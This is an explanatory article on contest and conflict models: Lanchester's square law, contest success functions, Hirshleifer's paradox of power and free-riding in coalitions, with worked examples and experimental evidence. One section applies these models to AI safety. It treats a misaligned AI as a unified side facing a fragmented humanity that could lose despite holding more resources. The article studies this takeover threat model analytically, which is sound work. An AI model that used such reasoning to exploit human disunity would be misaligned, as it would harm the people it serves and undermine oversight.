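# Contest and conflict models of unified versus fragmented coalitions

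## What the models compare

Contest and conflict models describe mathematically how each side in a struggle commits resources it cannot get back, such as soldiers, money or working hours, to improve its chance of winning. Economists, political scientists and military analysts use them to study wars, lobbying, lawsuits and elections. The simplest models treat each side as a single decision-maker. Some researchers study what changes when a side consists of several actors with their own interests.

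Suppose nine countries, each with 10 units of military resources, face a tenth country with 30. The nine have 90 units between them, and under a single general staff they would be strong favourites. But each government makes its own decisions. Each would prefer the others to do the fighting, some distrust their neighbours nearly as much as they fear the enemy, and their armies may reach the front one after another. The tenth country has none of these problems. The models calculate how much of the threefold advantage remains once every government has made its own choice, and the result varies considerably with the assumptions.

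### The terms

In a contest, each side spends effort it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. In a lawsuit, for example, both parties pay their lawyers, but only one wins. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict more generally as interactions in which the parties' costly inputs are "adversarially combined". In a war, for instance, one side's guns reduce what the other side's guns can achieve, whereas labour and machinery in a factory add to each other's output. The definition also covers armed peace, because what each country can get in a settlement depends partly on how a war would go.

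Effort is whatever a side commits to the contest, such as the shells an army fires. The prize is what the winner gets, such as a province. Some prizes are private, meaning that the winners must divide them. If five allies capture an oil field, each gets a fifth of it on average. Other prizes are public, meaning that one winner's benefit doesn't reduce another's. If five countries repel an invader, they all keep their independence.

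A public prize is a public good: like a flood barrier, it benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. Free-riding means contributing less because other people's efforts will benefit you anyway, as when a household behind the barrier skips its share of the bill. Free-riding remains a problem when the prize is private, because a higher chance of victory still helps every member of the side. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, call military contributions "mixed goods" when allies divide the spoils according to effort, because a country's troops protect its allies as well as itself and also earn that country a larger share.

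A unitary actor is a side whose effort is all chosen by one decision-maker with one goal, like an army whose commander can order a brigade to hold a hopeless position for the sake of the rest. A coalition is a side whose members choose separately and each weigh their own losses and gains, like the nine countries above. The distinction depends on who decides, not on size, so an army of a hundred thousand counts as unitary if its soldiers follow orders. Most real sides fall somewhere between the two.

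The last term is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Niou and Zeigler work out a case with three players and no alliances. Each player divides its resources between production and fighting, and the winner takes everything not spent on fighting. If each player has 30 units, each spends 20 on fighting in equilibrium. That leaves a prize of 30, which each player has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each can expect 10. If one player cut its spending to 10 while the others stayed at 20, the prize would grow to 40, but that player's chance of winning would drop to one in five, so it could expect only 8. Raising its spending to 30 would also leave it worse off. So all three stay at 20, even though each could expect 20 if they could bind themselves to spend only 10.

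Theorists get most of their results about coalitions by comparing the members' equilibrium choices with what a single commander would have chosen for all of them. According to *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, the equilibrium assumes that people are purely self-interested, fully rational and correct about what others will do. Subjects in those experiments often put in far more effort than the equilibrium amount, in some studies up to five times as much, so the equilibrium is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast.

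### Three ways to lose strength

The most familiar loss occurs when members withhold effort. Suppose sending one more regiment would cost its government 3 units and raise the coalition's chance of victory by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the nine countries. A single commander would send the regiment because the countries' combined gain of 9 units exceeds the cost. Deciding for itself, the government would keep it at home because its own gain is only 1 unit.

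Economists study this with group contests. In the standard set-up, as Sheremeta describes it, two groups compete for a prize, and all members choose their effort independently and simultaneously. An aggregation rule determines each group's strength from the sum of its members' efforts, or from only the lowest or highest effort. Another formula converts the two groups' strengths into chances of winning, and a sharing rule sets what each member of the winning group receives. The amount of free-riding depends on all of these, as well as on group size and how much members differ in their cost of effort. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of alliance models, Bloch (2010) adds that small members tend to rely on large ones, and gives the United States in NATO as an example of a large ally carrying a disproportionate share of the burden.

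Members can also direct effort against each other. They may fight openly, keep troops on a shared border that the front could have used, or save their strength for the dispute over the spoils after victory. For this reason, Konrad (2011), in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, considers a hold-up problem alongside the free-rider problem. An ally that contributes heavily to the common victory cannot take its contribution back, and it may then get little in the dispute over the spoils. If it foresees this, it contributes less. The hold-up problem is therefore partly a form of withheld effort, although it arises from the expected dispute.

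Models of conflict within alliances are built for these cases, and there have been many. Niou and Zeigler note that Russia and the Ottoman Empire had fought ten wars against each other before they signed an alliance in 1833, and fought three more in the following 81 years. In the 1980s the Arab states of the Gulf paid for Saddam Hussein's war against Iran but also formed a defensive council, partly as a hedge against Saddam, who invaded one of them, Kuwait, in 1990. Niou and Zeigler cite a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001.

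In Niou and Zeigler's model, distrust of this kind raises a coalition's chance of beating its common enemy, because allies that fear each other arm more and free-ride less. The result depends on weapons that can be used against the enemy first and the ally later, unlike a garrison that has to stay on the ally's border and can't help fight the enemy.

The remaining loss can occur even without shirking or distrust, when members commit all their resources against the enemy but fail to combine them at the same time and place. A standard group contest model cannot show this loss because its formula combines all efforts at once. Attrition models can, because they follow two forces over time as each wears the other down.

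The classic illustration comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) imagined a Blue and a Red force of 1,000 men each, equal in quality and armed with modern guns, with Red split into two halves that Blue fights in turn. Blue loses about 134 men destroying the first half and has lost 293 in total by the time it destroys the second. This follows from what he named the N-square law, under which fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. He thought the penalty for dividing a force had been much smaller in the age of swords, when one man ordinarily faced one man however many were waiting behind him. The penalty therefore depends on weapons as well as politics. Lanchester also calculated how much larger a fleet must be if "political or strategic necessities" force its owner to divide it.

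A remedy for one of these losses may not reduce the others. A joint headquarters can bring regiments to the same battlefield at the same time, but it cannot use regiments that governments have kept at home. A treaty that fixes the division of the spoils in advance may calm the allies' fear of each other without making any of them less eager to leave the fighting to the rest.

### Where the models come from

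The military strand is the oldest. Lanchester first published his argument as articles in the journal *Engineering* in the autumn of 1914. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, describes Lanchester's law as a simple mathematical expression of the principle of concentration. According to *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter in an operations research journal, the American naval officer Bradley Fiske had anticipated Lanchester in an essay that won the US Naval Institute's prize for 1905.

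The study of free-riding in groups goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that small groups should be more effective than large ones because their members free-ride less. A year later Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances, but they considered one alliance facing a fixed threat, with no enemy that could respond. Gordon Tullock included competing opponents in his model of rent-seeking (spending money to win a favour such as a monopoly, without producing anything), which he introduced in 1967 and developed in 1980. It gave economists a formula for calculating each rival's chance of winning from the efforts of all of them. Skaperdas and Vaidya trace such formulas back to work by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1954.

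The American economist Jack Hirshleifer then made conflict itself a subject of study. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he argued that people can make a living by producing and trading or by taking what others have produced, and that economists had studied the first almost exclusively. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991), which bears directly on the nine countries and the tenth, showed that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, and so often improve their position relative to richer ones. The richer side pulls further ahead only when the contest is decisive enough, meaning that a lead in effort brings a large gain in the chance of winning.

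### Why people ask about AI, and the two quantities to estimate

People who work on AI safety worry about a version of the nine-against-one case. In it, a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would act as a unit, or many copies of it would, while humanity went on acting as a collection of governments, companies and factions. Humanity might hold most of the resources and still lose. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes, for the sake of argument, that a group of humans can match any influence-gaining strategy open to an unaligned AI of similar size. But a group that cannot act together may be unable to copy a strategy that depends on acting together.

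The models can be applied to this question using two quantities. One is the resource ratio, R, which is the larger side's resources divided by the smaller side's, adjusted for quality. For the nine countries against the tenth, R is 90 divided by 30, or 3. If each unit of the tenth country's forces were worth one and a half of any other country's, its 30 units would count as 45 and R would fall to 2.

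Coordination efficiency, k, is the fraction of a divided side's nominal strength that it uses effectively. A coalition with a k of 1 performs as well as the same members would under one decision-maker. The coordination loss is 1 − k. Lanchester's divided Red force shows how one might measure k. Red's two halves, 1,000 men in total, inflicted 293 casualties on Blue. By Lanchester's equations, a single force of about 707 men would have inflicted the same number, so k is about 0.71.

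The product kR is the larger side's effective strength divided by its opponent's. The sides are level when kR equals 1, so the larger side keeps its lead as long as k stays above 1/R. It loses that lead if it wastes two thirds of its strength when R is 3, or just a sixth when R is 1.2.

The three kinds of loss multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine countries commit 80% of what a single commander would, point 90% of that at the enemy, and get 70% of that to the right place in time. Then k is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5, and a threefold advantage shrinks to about one and a half. Real estimates will not multiply so cleanly. If Niou and Zeigler are right, more distrust can mean less free-riding, so an analyst cannot measure each loss in a separate setting and multiply the results as if the losses were independent.

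The product kR assumes that the smaller side is perfectly unified, which a real opponent may not be. It also assumes that both sides would commit the same share of their resources if each had a single decision-maker, but Hirshleifer's paradox gives a reason to expect the poorer side to commit a larger share. That difference would exist even if the richer side were perfectly united, so it needs an adjustment separate from the one for coordination losses. A lead also does not guarantee victory, and an effective advantage of 1.5 to 1 may raise the chance of winning a little or a lot, depending on how sharply that chance responds to effort.

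## How effort turns into a chance of winning

Whether a lead of 1.5 to 1 is worth a little or a lot depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. Economists most often use the ratio form, which comes from Tullock's model of rent-seeking. If one side commits effort x and the other commits y, the first side's chance of winning is

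p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. The formula makes the first side's odds of winning equal to (x/y)^m, so a 2-to-1 lead gives odds of 2 to 1 when m is 1, 4 to 1 when m is 2 and 16 to 1 when m is 4. As percentages:

| Lead in effort | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
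| 3 to 1 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

When m is 1, the formula is the lottery rule, under which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes one setting that produces this rule. Several firms compete to find the best design for a new product. Each pays for a number of trials with random results, and the firm with the best result wins. A firm that runs 20 of the 30 trials has a two-in-three chance of winning.

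Luck matters less as m rises. With m near zero, the contest is close to a coin toss. As m goes to infinity, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which the side with more effort is certain to win and neither side recovers its effort. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations belong at this extreme, because the larger force (adjusted for quality) always wins.

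### Ratios or differences

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form had a serious flaw. A side that commits nothing loses everything, even if its opponent commits almost nothing. Yet countries sometimes surrender without a fight and keep something, since it costs the victor effort to find and carry off all the spoils. He proposed making the chance of winning depend on the difference between the efforts:

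p = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y − x)))

Here s measures how strongly a lead in effort affects the chance of winning. When s is 0.04, a side that commits 20 units of effort against 10 wins 60% of the time, and a side that commits 200 against 100 wins 98% of the time. The lottery rule gives that side a 67% chance in both cases.

Hirshleifer also argued that a force gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Under the difference form, extra effort does raise the chance of winning most when the two sides' efforts are equal, but under the ratio form it does so at a lower level, about 79% of the enemy's effort when m is 3. As support, he cited the military analyst Trevor Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which are steepest close to equal strength. But the difference form also implies, oddly, that if s stays the same, ten extra soldiers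 change the chance of winning as much between two armies of 100,000 as between two patrols.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit wars on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that remain effective, and the difference form to suit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

### What the axioms justify

In 1996 Skaperdas showed which assumptions lead to each formula. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009) lists five axioms. The chances of winning must be probabilities that add up to one. More effort must raise a side's own chance and lower its rivals'. The chances must depend only on effort, not on who makes it. If one contestant drops out, the others' relative chances must stay the same. The result between any two contestants must not depend on what a third does.

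Together these axioms imply that each side's chance of winning is some increasing function of its effort, divided by the sum of that function over all the sides. A sixth axiom determines the specific formula. It is the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family of intermediate formulas from mixtures of these two requirements.

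The axioms don't determine the value of m or which sixth axiom holds in war. Some of the first five are doubtful. The one about third parties fails if a third army attacks only one of the other two, and Jia and colleagues cite research suggesting that it fails in many real contests. The requirement that only effort counts rules out a defender's advantage, but modellers can restore it by giving each side's effort its own weight. They can also allow for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator.

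### How much each side commits

So far the efforts have been given. To find what each side would choose, suppose that the first side values the prize at V, the second values it at W, and each unit of effort costs one unit. The first side's expected gain is pV − x, so it should add effort until one more unit raises pV by exactly 1. Under the ratio form, one more unit raises p by m·p(1 − p)/x. The two sides' best choices therefore satisfy

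x = m·p(1 − p)·V and y = m·p(1 − p)·W

Dividing one by the other gives x/y = V/W, so each side commits effort in proportion to how much it values the prize. A side whose effort costs half as much behaves like a side that values the prize twice as much.

If both sides value the prize at 100, each spends m × 25 and has an even chance of winning. At m = 1, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize's value. At m = 2, each spends 50 and expects to gain nothing. Above m = 2, no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, because a side that expected to lose money would drop out and its rival would then spend less. The sides have to randomise instead. In the all-pay auction, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100 and spends 50 on average.

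If the first side instead values the prize at 400 and the second still values it at 100, they spend 64 and 16 at m = 1, and the first side wins 80% of the time. With valuations this unequal, there is no equilibrium in which each side spends a fixed amount once m exceeds about 1.2.

The difference form gives very different answers to the same two problems. Hirshleifer worked them out with s at 0.04:

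| Valuations | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, s = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | Each spends 25 | Neither spends anything |
| 400 and 100 | 64 against 16; first side wins 80% | 65.8 against 0; first side wins 93% |

In the first row, peace is impossible under the ratio form. If neither side has any weapons, the smallest purchase raises the buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so at least one side always buys. Under the difference form, the first unit raises the chance by only one percentage point. With a prize of 100, that increase is worth exactly what the unit costs, so neither side gains by arming. In the second row, the weaker side submits because it has a 7% chance without spending anything, and raising that chance would cost more than it is worth. A later paper, *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that the same model has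 a single equilibrium, which takes the form of peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Across 30 laboratory experiments with contests between individuals, Sheremeta found median spending 72% above equilibrium, which would raise the earlier figure of 25 units to 43. Experiments support the theory's predictions about the direction of changes in effort better than its predictions about amounts, since subjects in group contests do put in more effort when the winning rule is more decisive.

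### The paradox of power

In the contests above, each unit of effort reduced a side's payoff by a fixed amount. In Hirshleifer's 1991 model of the paradox of power, as in Niou and Zeigler's three-player example, fighting uses up resources that a side could have put into production. The two sides' output goes into a common pool, and the ratio form determines how they divide it, so p is now a side's share of the pool.

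Let the two sides have resources A and B and put x and y into fighting. In the simplest version, the pool is what remains, A + B − x − y. If the first side moves one more unit into fighting, its share rises by m·p(1 − p)/x. The pool also shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received the fraction p. It stops when the gain equals the loss, and the second side reasons in the same way, so

x = m(1 − p) × pool and y = m·p × pool

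Suppose x were larger than y. The first side's share p would then be above one half, but with p above one half the two conditions make x smaller than y. The same contradiction arises if y is larger. So x and y must be equal, each side gets half the pool, and solving for the amounts gives

x = y = m(A + B) / (2(1 + m))

The two sides fight equally hard and end up equally well off, however unequal they were at the start. This holds as long as the poorer side can afford its half of the fighting. If B is the poorer side, B must be at least m(A + B)/(2(1 + m)), which rearranges to

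A/B ≤ (2 + m)/m

The limit is 3 to 1 at m = 1, 2 to 1 at m = 2 and 1.5 to 1 at m = 4.

The nine countries and the tenth are exactly at the first of these limits. If a single commander ran the nine, eliminating coordination loss, and m were 1, the nine would put 30 of their 90 units into fighting and the tenth would put in all 30 of its own. The nine would produce all 60 units of output, and each side would take 30.

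The poorer side fights harder because it has less to lose by neglecting production. The richer side produces most of what the poorer side can hope to consume, and the poorer side gets it by fighting. The richer side has more to lose, since every soldier it raises is one less worker adding to a joint output that it mostly produces itself. Hirshleifer used this to explain, among other things, why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor. According to Hwang's summary, he also found that making the two sides' work more complementary doesn't reliably favour peace.

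When m is higher, the poorer side runs out of resources before it can match the richer one. With 90 units against 30, the model gives:

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer side's fighting | 30 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| Poorer side's fighting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Output left to divide | 60 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Richer side's income | 30 | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| Poorer side's income | 30 | 19.3 | 10.4 |

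At m = 2, the richer side's 3-to-1 lead shrinks to about 1.7 to 1. At m = 4, it grows instead, to about 3.7 to 1. In this version of the model, the richer side can increase its lead only if m is above 3.

The result also depends on a prize that fighting uses up. If two sides contest an outside prize of fixed value, such as a third country's oil field, they may still spend equal amounts, but the richer side keeps whatever it didn't spend. If they are fighting for survival, with nothing else worth saving resources for, both commit everything they have. A side with 90 units facing one with 30 then wins 75% of the time at m = 1 and 99% at m = 4, and the paradox disappears. Rivalry within one side can also overturn the result.

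### Results that come from the formula

Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, prove that the ratio form contains another assumption for every positive m, which they call suppression. Extra effort by the side that is ahead makes the other side's effort less effective. Suppose that under the lottery rule the leader has committed 20 and the trailing side 10. More effort from the trailing side then raises its chance at a rate of about 2.2 percentage points per unit. If the leader goes up to 30, that rate falls to about 1.9.

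In some contests the opposite seems likely. When a leading firm spends more on research and its discoveries leak out, a trailing rival can get more from its own laboratory than before. Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment. To allow for both, they replace the ratio form with

p = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + a·x·y)

where c sets the return to the first units of effort and b sets how quickly returns decline. There is suppression when a is positive and empowerment when a is negative.

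Some standard conclusions of contest theory reverse with the sign of a. Each side's uncertainty about the other's costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. An organiser who wants the most effort should keep the contestants' costs secret under suppression and reveal them under empowerment. Hirshleifer's difference form doesn't avoid the problem, because with the usual bell-shaped noise it is also suppressive between nearly equal sides, and it can never be empowering throughout.

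Their formula gives probabilities below 0 or above 1 when efforts are very unequal, so they have to cut it off at those limits. They also don't fit it to data. It is more useful as a warning about the ratio form than as a replacement for it. A model that uses the ratio form will tend to show a weaker side reducing its effort as a stronger one arms, whether or not that happens in the war being modeled. It may not happen when the weaker army can capture or copy its enemy's weapons.

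### Estimates from battles and wars

Ideally the form and the exponent would come from data, but few researchers have tried to estimate them. The main data set on battles, compiled by Dupuy's organisation, covers engagements from 1600 into the twentieth century. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe its weaknesses. The historians who scored each army's morale and leadership already knew who had won. Many figures for artillery and tanks are missing. For the Second World War, the data set gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so researchers cannot fit a formula based on differences.

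Hwang built a general formula that includes the ratio and difference forms as special cases and fitted it to this data. The ratio form fitted the European wars of the seventeenth century better. Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri (2016) knew of no other comparison of the forms for human warfare, and judged that Hwang's had important limitations. They also cite a battle in the American Civil War in which Lee's army beat one twice its size. The lottery rule gives the smaller army a one in three chance of winning such a battle, and m = 4 gives it one in 17, but we can't tell from a single battle which is right.

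In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt studied what decided battles between 1600 and 1973. Jia and Skaperdas report that raising the attacker's force ratio by one from its average of about 2.2 added about 5 percentage points to its chance of success. Better leadership added 45 points and better morale 27, while technology had no clear effect. The 5-point figure doesn't identify m, because it fits both an m of about one half, where numbers matter little, and an m above 3, where a side with a twofold lead is already very likely to win and has little left to gain.

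Data on whole wars suggest a lower m. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, compare conflicts since the middle of the twentieth century and find that 12% more military spending is associated with a 0.52% higher probability of winning. Between evenly matched sides, the lottery rule predicts a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Their result would imply an m of 0.2 or less, but it should not be taken literally, because a national budget is not the same as effort committed to a particular war, and governments may spend more when they expect a hard one. Most of the conflicts are also civil wars, and only about 30% have a clear victor on record.

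Even a good estimate of m from battles would not apply directly to wars. Suppose a side has a 1.5-to-1 lead and m is 1 in each battle, so that it wins 60% of them. If the battles are independent and the first side to win four wins the war, that side wins the war 71% of the time, which corresponds to an m of about 2.2 for the war as a whole. That figure would be lower if the losing side could retreat, regroup or find new allies between battles.

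Effort is also hard to measure, and it changes with how the fighting is going, since a winning army may hold back its reserves and a beaten one may give up. Sports statistics avoid some of these problems. Jia compared formulas using American professional basketball games, leaving out those where one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then tend to rest their best players. The probit form, which is closely related to Hirshleifer's difference form but uses the normal distribution, fit best. But the statistician Hal Stern found almost no difference between rival formulas in a season of baseball data, and Jia and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

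None of this evidence establishes the value of m for a large war. Values from well below 1 to about 4 remain defensible, so a united side with a threefold lead in effort could be anything from a modest favourite to almost certain to win.

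## Free-riding and the size of the group

In the contests so far, one decision-maker chose all of a side's effort. When the members of a side choose separately, each is tempted to free-ride on the others. Mancur Olson thought this problem was worse in larger groups, writing in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) cites a similar argument by Vilfredo Pareto, who imagined a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. Pareto expected the one person to lobby hard and the thousand to resist weakly. Each of the thousand has only a franc to lose and can stay at home without noticeably changing the result.

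Economists call Olson's conclusion the group-size paradox. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, define it by how a group's chance of winning changes when it gains a member with the same stake as the others. The paradox holds strictly if the chance falls, and weakly if it falls or stays the same.

### Olson's argument in equations

Suppose n members face a unitary opponent. Each member values victory at w, and the opponent values the prize at v. The members' efforts add up to X, and the opponent's effort is Y. Every unit of effort costs one unit, and the lottery rule decides the winner.

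One more unit from any member raises the coalition's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)², so that member should keep adding effort until w·Y/(X + Y)² equals 1. The opponent should stop when v·X/(X + Y)² equals 1. Putting the two conditions together gives

X/Y = w/v

The number of members does not appear. The coalition fights as hard as one member would fight alone, however many members it has.

If the members split a private prize equally, w is v/n. The coalition commits 1/n as much as its opponent and wins with probability 1/(n + 1). A coalition of nine wins 10% of the time, and Pareto's thousand would defeat the measure about once in a thousand attempts. If the prize is public, w equals v and the coalition wins half the time, whatever its size.

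Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg first derived the result for public prizes in 1990. *Essays in Contest Theory* (Simeonov 2020) describes their example, in which two towns of different sizes compete to have a local authority clean up their air. When someone moves to one of the towns and starts lobbying, the other residents cut back by exactly as much as the newcomer contributes, and the two towns end up equally likely to win. In Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's terms, the group-size paradox holds here only weakly.

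A single commander would take every member's gain into account. With a public prize those gains add up to nv, so the commander would commit n times as much as the opponent, and a group of nine would win 90% of the time instead of 50%. With a private prize the gains add up to v, so the commander would have no better than an even chance of winning.

### When each extra unit costs more

If each unit of effort costs the same, the equilibrium determines the coalition's total effort but not who supplies it. One member could supply all of it. That is implausible for most real efforts, because the more a member has already given, the more the next unit costs. Esteban and Ray point out that a volunteer has only 24 hours in a day and that lenders rarely let a lobby borrow without limit. A country can recruit its first soldiers from among the unemployed, but eventually it has to take people from farms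 and power stations.

To allow for this, let effort x cost x^b/b, so that the next unit costs x^(b − 1). Costs are constant when b is 1. When b is 2, the cost of the next unit doubles if effort doubles. Each of n identical members now supplies X/n, and the conditions become

w·p(1 − p)/X = (X/n)^(b − 1) and v·p(1 − p)/Y = Y^(b − 1)

where p is the coalition's chance of winning. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

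X/Y = (n^(b − 1)·w/v)^(1/b)

For a private prize this is n^((b − 2)/b), and for a public prize it is n^((b − 1)/b). A commander fighting for a public prize would reach a ratio of n. With 100 members, the chances of winning are:

| Cost exponent b | Private prize | Public prize | Public prize under one commander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 82% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
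| 4 | 91% | 97% | 99% |

At b = 2 the effort ratios behind these chances are 1, 10 and 100. A larger group has an advantage because it can spread the work. The cost of effort is 50 for one person who supplies 10 units, but only 5 in total for ten people who supply one unit each. In the public case each of the 100 members contributes a tenth as much as the opponent, so together they contribute ten times as much. *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts* (Cheikbossian and Fayat, 2018) derives a more general formula that covers private prizes, public prizes and mixtures of the two. If members' efforts add up, the larger group is more likely to win when b is above 2 for a private prize and above 1 for a public one.

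Large groups can therefore be likely to win and still waste most of their strength. If coordination efficiency k is the coalition's effort ratio divided by the ratio a commander would reach, then

k = n^(−1/b)

The formula is the same for private and public prizes, because a private prize lowers the commander's and the members' efforts in the same proportion. With 100 members and b = 2, k is 0.1, but the coalition still wins 91% of the time because it started with a hundredfold advantage.

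The nine countries have much less to spare. Suppose a country's costs rise with the share of its resources it commits, b is 2, and the tenth country values survival three times as much as each of the others does because it is three times as large. A commander of the nine would reach an effort ratio of 3 to 1 and win 75% of the time. Governments deciding for themselves would reach 1 to 1, so k is one third and free-riding alone cancels the threefold advantage.

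Esteban and Ray argue that if small groups were more effective, a ruler who split an opponent into smaller groups would make the opposition stronger. Yet rulers have used divide and conquer for centuries, which Esteban and Ray take as a sign that the conditions for Olson's paradox are uncommon.

### Mixed prizes and sharing rules

Many prizes are partly private and partly public. A region that wins autonomy may gain both self-government, which all its people enjoy, and mineral revenue, which they must divide. Esteban and Ray prove that larger groups are more likely to win if the public part's share of what a member receives is at least 2 − b. This condition always holds when b is 2 or more, and when b is 1.5 it requires the public part to be at least half.

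As a group grows, the public part makes up more of each member's benefit, because only the private part is divided among the members. Suppose victory gives every member a public benefit worth 10 and gives the group 100 to divide equally. In a group of five, each member gets 10 from the public part and 20 from the private part. In a group of ten, each member gets 10 from each. With b at 1.5, adding members lowers the group's chance of winning until it has ten members and raises it after that.

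Esteban and Ray find that when the prize is purely private, members of larger groups always do worse than members of smaller ones, even when the larger groups win more often. Members of larger groups do better when the prize is purely public.

These results assume that the winners split the private part equally. In 1991 Shmuel Nitzan considered groups that share some of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. If effort alone counts, a member who supplies x of the coalition's X units can expect

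(X/(X + Y))·(x/X)·v = x·v/(X + Y)

This is exactly what the member would expect as an independent contestant in a lottery for the whole prize. Nine members and their opponent become ten equal contestants, so the nine together win 90% of the time.

With constant costs and a prize of 100, nine members who share the prize by effort spend 81 between them and can expect winnings of 90, for a net gain of 9. Under equal shares they spend 1 and can expect winnings of 10, which also leaves 9. A commander would have them spend 25 and win half the time, for a net gain of 25. Equal sharing produces too little effort, and sharing by effort produces too much, because the members then compete with each other as well as with the enemy.

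Groups therefore have a reason to mix the two rules. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda let each group choose its mixture unseen by the others, and assume that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The paradox then disappears unless the prize is purely private. They also find that the groups most likely to win divide the prize more evenly, because weaker incentives are enough for them.

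A military coalition can use such a rule only if its members can measure one another's efforts and trust that the agreement will outlast the victory, when the allies may fight over the spoils. The rule can apply to territory, but not to a public prize such as the survival of all the members, because the coalition can't give a larger share of it to an ally that fights harder.

### Is survival a public prize?

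Survival fits the definition of a public prize well, so a coalition fighting for it can add members without reducing what each would gain from winning. For a coalition of 100 fighting to survive, the public column of the table above therefore applies rather than the private one.

In the equations, though, a member's stake is the difference between their position if the coalition wins and their position if it loses. Stakes can vary greatly even among members who would all enjoy victory in full. When b is 2 and members have the same costs, the coalition's effort ratio is the square root of the ratio of the members' combined stakes to v. A hundred members with full stakes of v each reach an effort ratio of 10. If ninety of them have only a tenth as much at stake as the other ten, the combined stakes fall from 100v to 19v, the effort ratio falls to about 4.4, and the chance of losing rises from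 9% to 19%.

Distance could explain such a gap, since an invader may never reach the far side of an ocean. Doubt has the same effect, because a government that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance the threat is real will value the common defence at a tenth of what a convinced government would. An attack may end the doubt, but by then it could be too late to build an army.

The enemy can also create the gap on purpose. If a country believes the enemy's promise to leave it nine tenths of what it has, its stake falls to a tenth. The enemy gives up nothing by making this offer unless it wins. It could do still better by offering the same terms only to countries that stay out of the war, which would then contribute nothing. Such separate deals let the enemy grant survival to some countries and withhold it from others. But the enemy may have little reason to keep its word after winning, when no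 one is left to enforce the deal.

The coalition may also do better than the model predicts, because the model counts the full cost of members' effort whether they win or lose. A government that would lose its whole treasury in a defeat saves little by holding money back, so its real cost of fighting is lower than the model assumes.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory subjects free-ride much less than these equations predict. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared individuals with groups of four in contests for a public prize under the lottery rule. In equilibrium, a side spends a quarter of the prize's value whether it has one member or four. The groups spent substantially more than the individuals, and both spent more than the equilibrium amount.

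The overspending mentioned earlier, of up to five times the equilibrium amount, comes from this experiment and a similar one in Sheremeta's review, where groups of four faced each other. If each group had been run by a commander who counted the gains to all four members, the groups would have spent four times the equilibrium amount. At the top of the range, then, free-riding had effectively disappeared, and the groups spent more than was in even their collective interest.

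Larger groups also win more often than theory predicts. In one experiment in Sheremeta's review, a group of three competed against a group of five. In equilibrium, if the winners share the prize equally, each member of the smaller group contributes almost three times as much as each member of the larger one, and the smaller group wins 62.5% of the time. If they share it according to effort, everyone contributes the same amount and the larger group wins 62.5% of the time. In the experiment, the larger group was more likely to win under both rules. In an earlier version, where subjects could only contribute everything or nothing, members of the larger group contributed less on average, but their group still won more often. Sheremeta found no experiment in which the smaller group had the advantage.

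Experiments do show free-riding in individual effort. March and Sahm (2023), in *The perks of being in the smaller team*, divided six subjects into a pair and a team of four. Each subject's effort counted both in a contest among all six and in a contest between the two teams, in which the winning team's members split a prize equally. In equilibrium, each member of the pair invests twice as much as each member of the larger team, so the two teams invest the same total. In the laboratory, each member of the pair invested only 42% more on average, so the team of four invested about 40% more in total than the pair.

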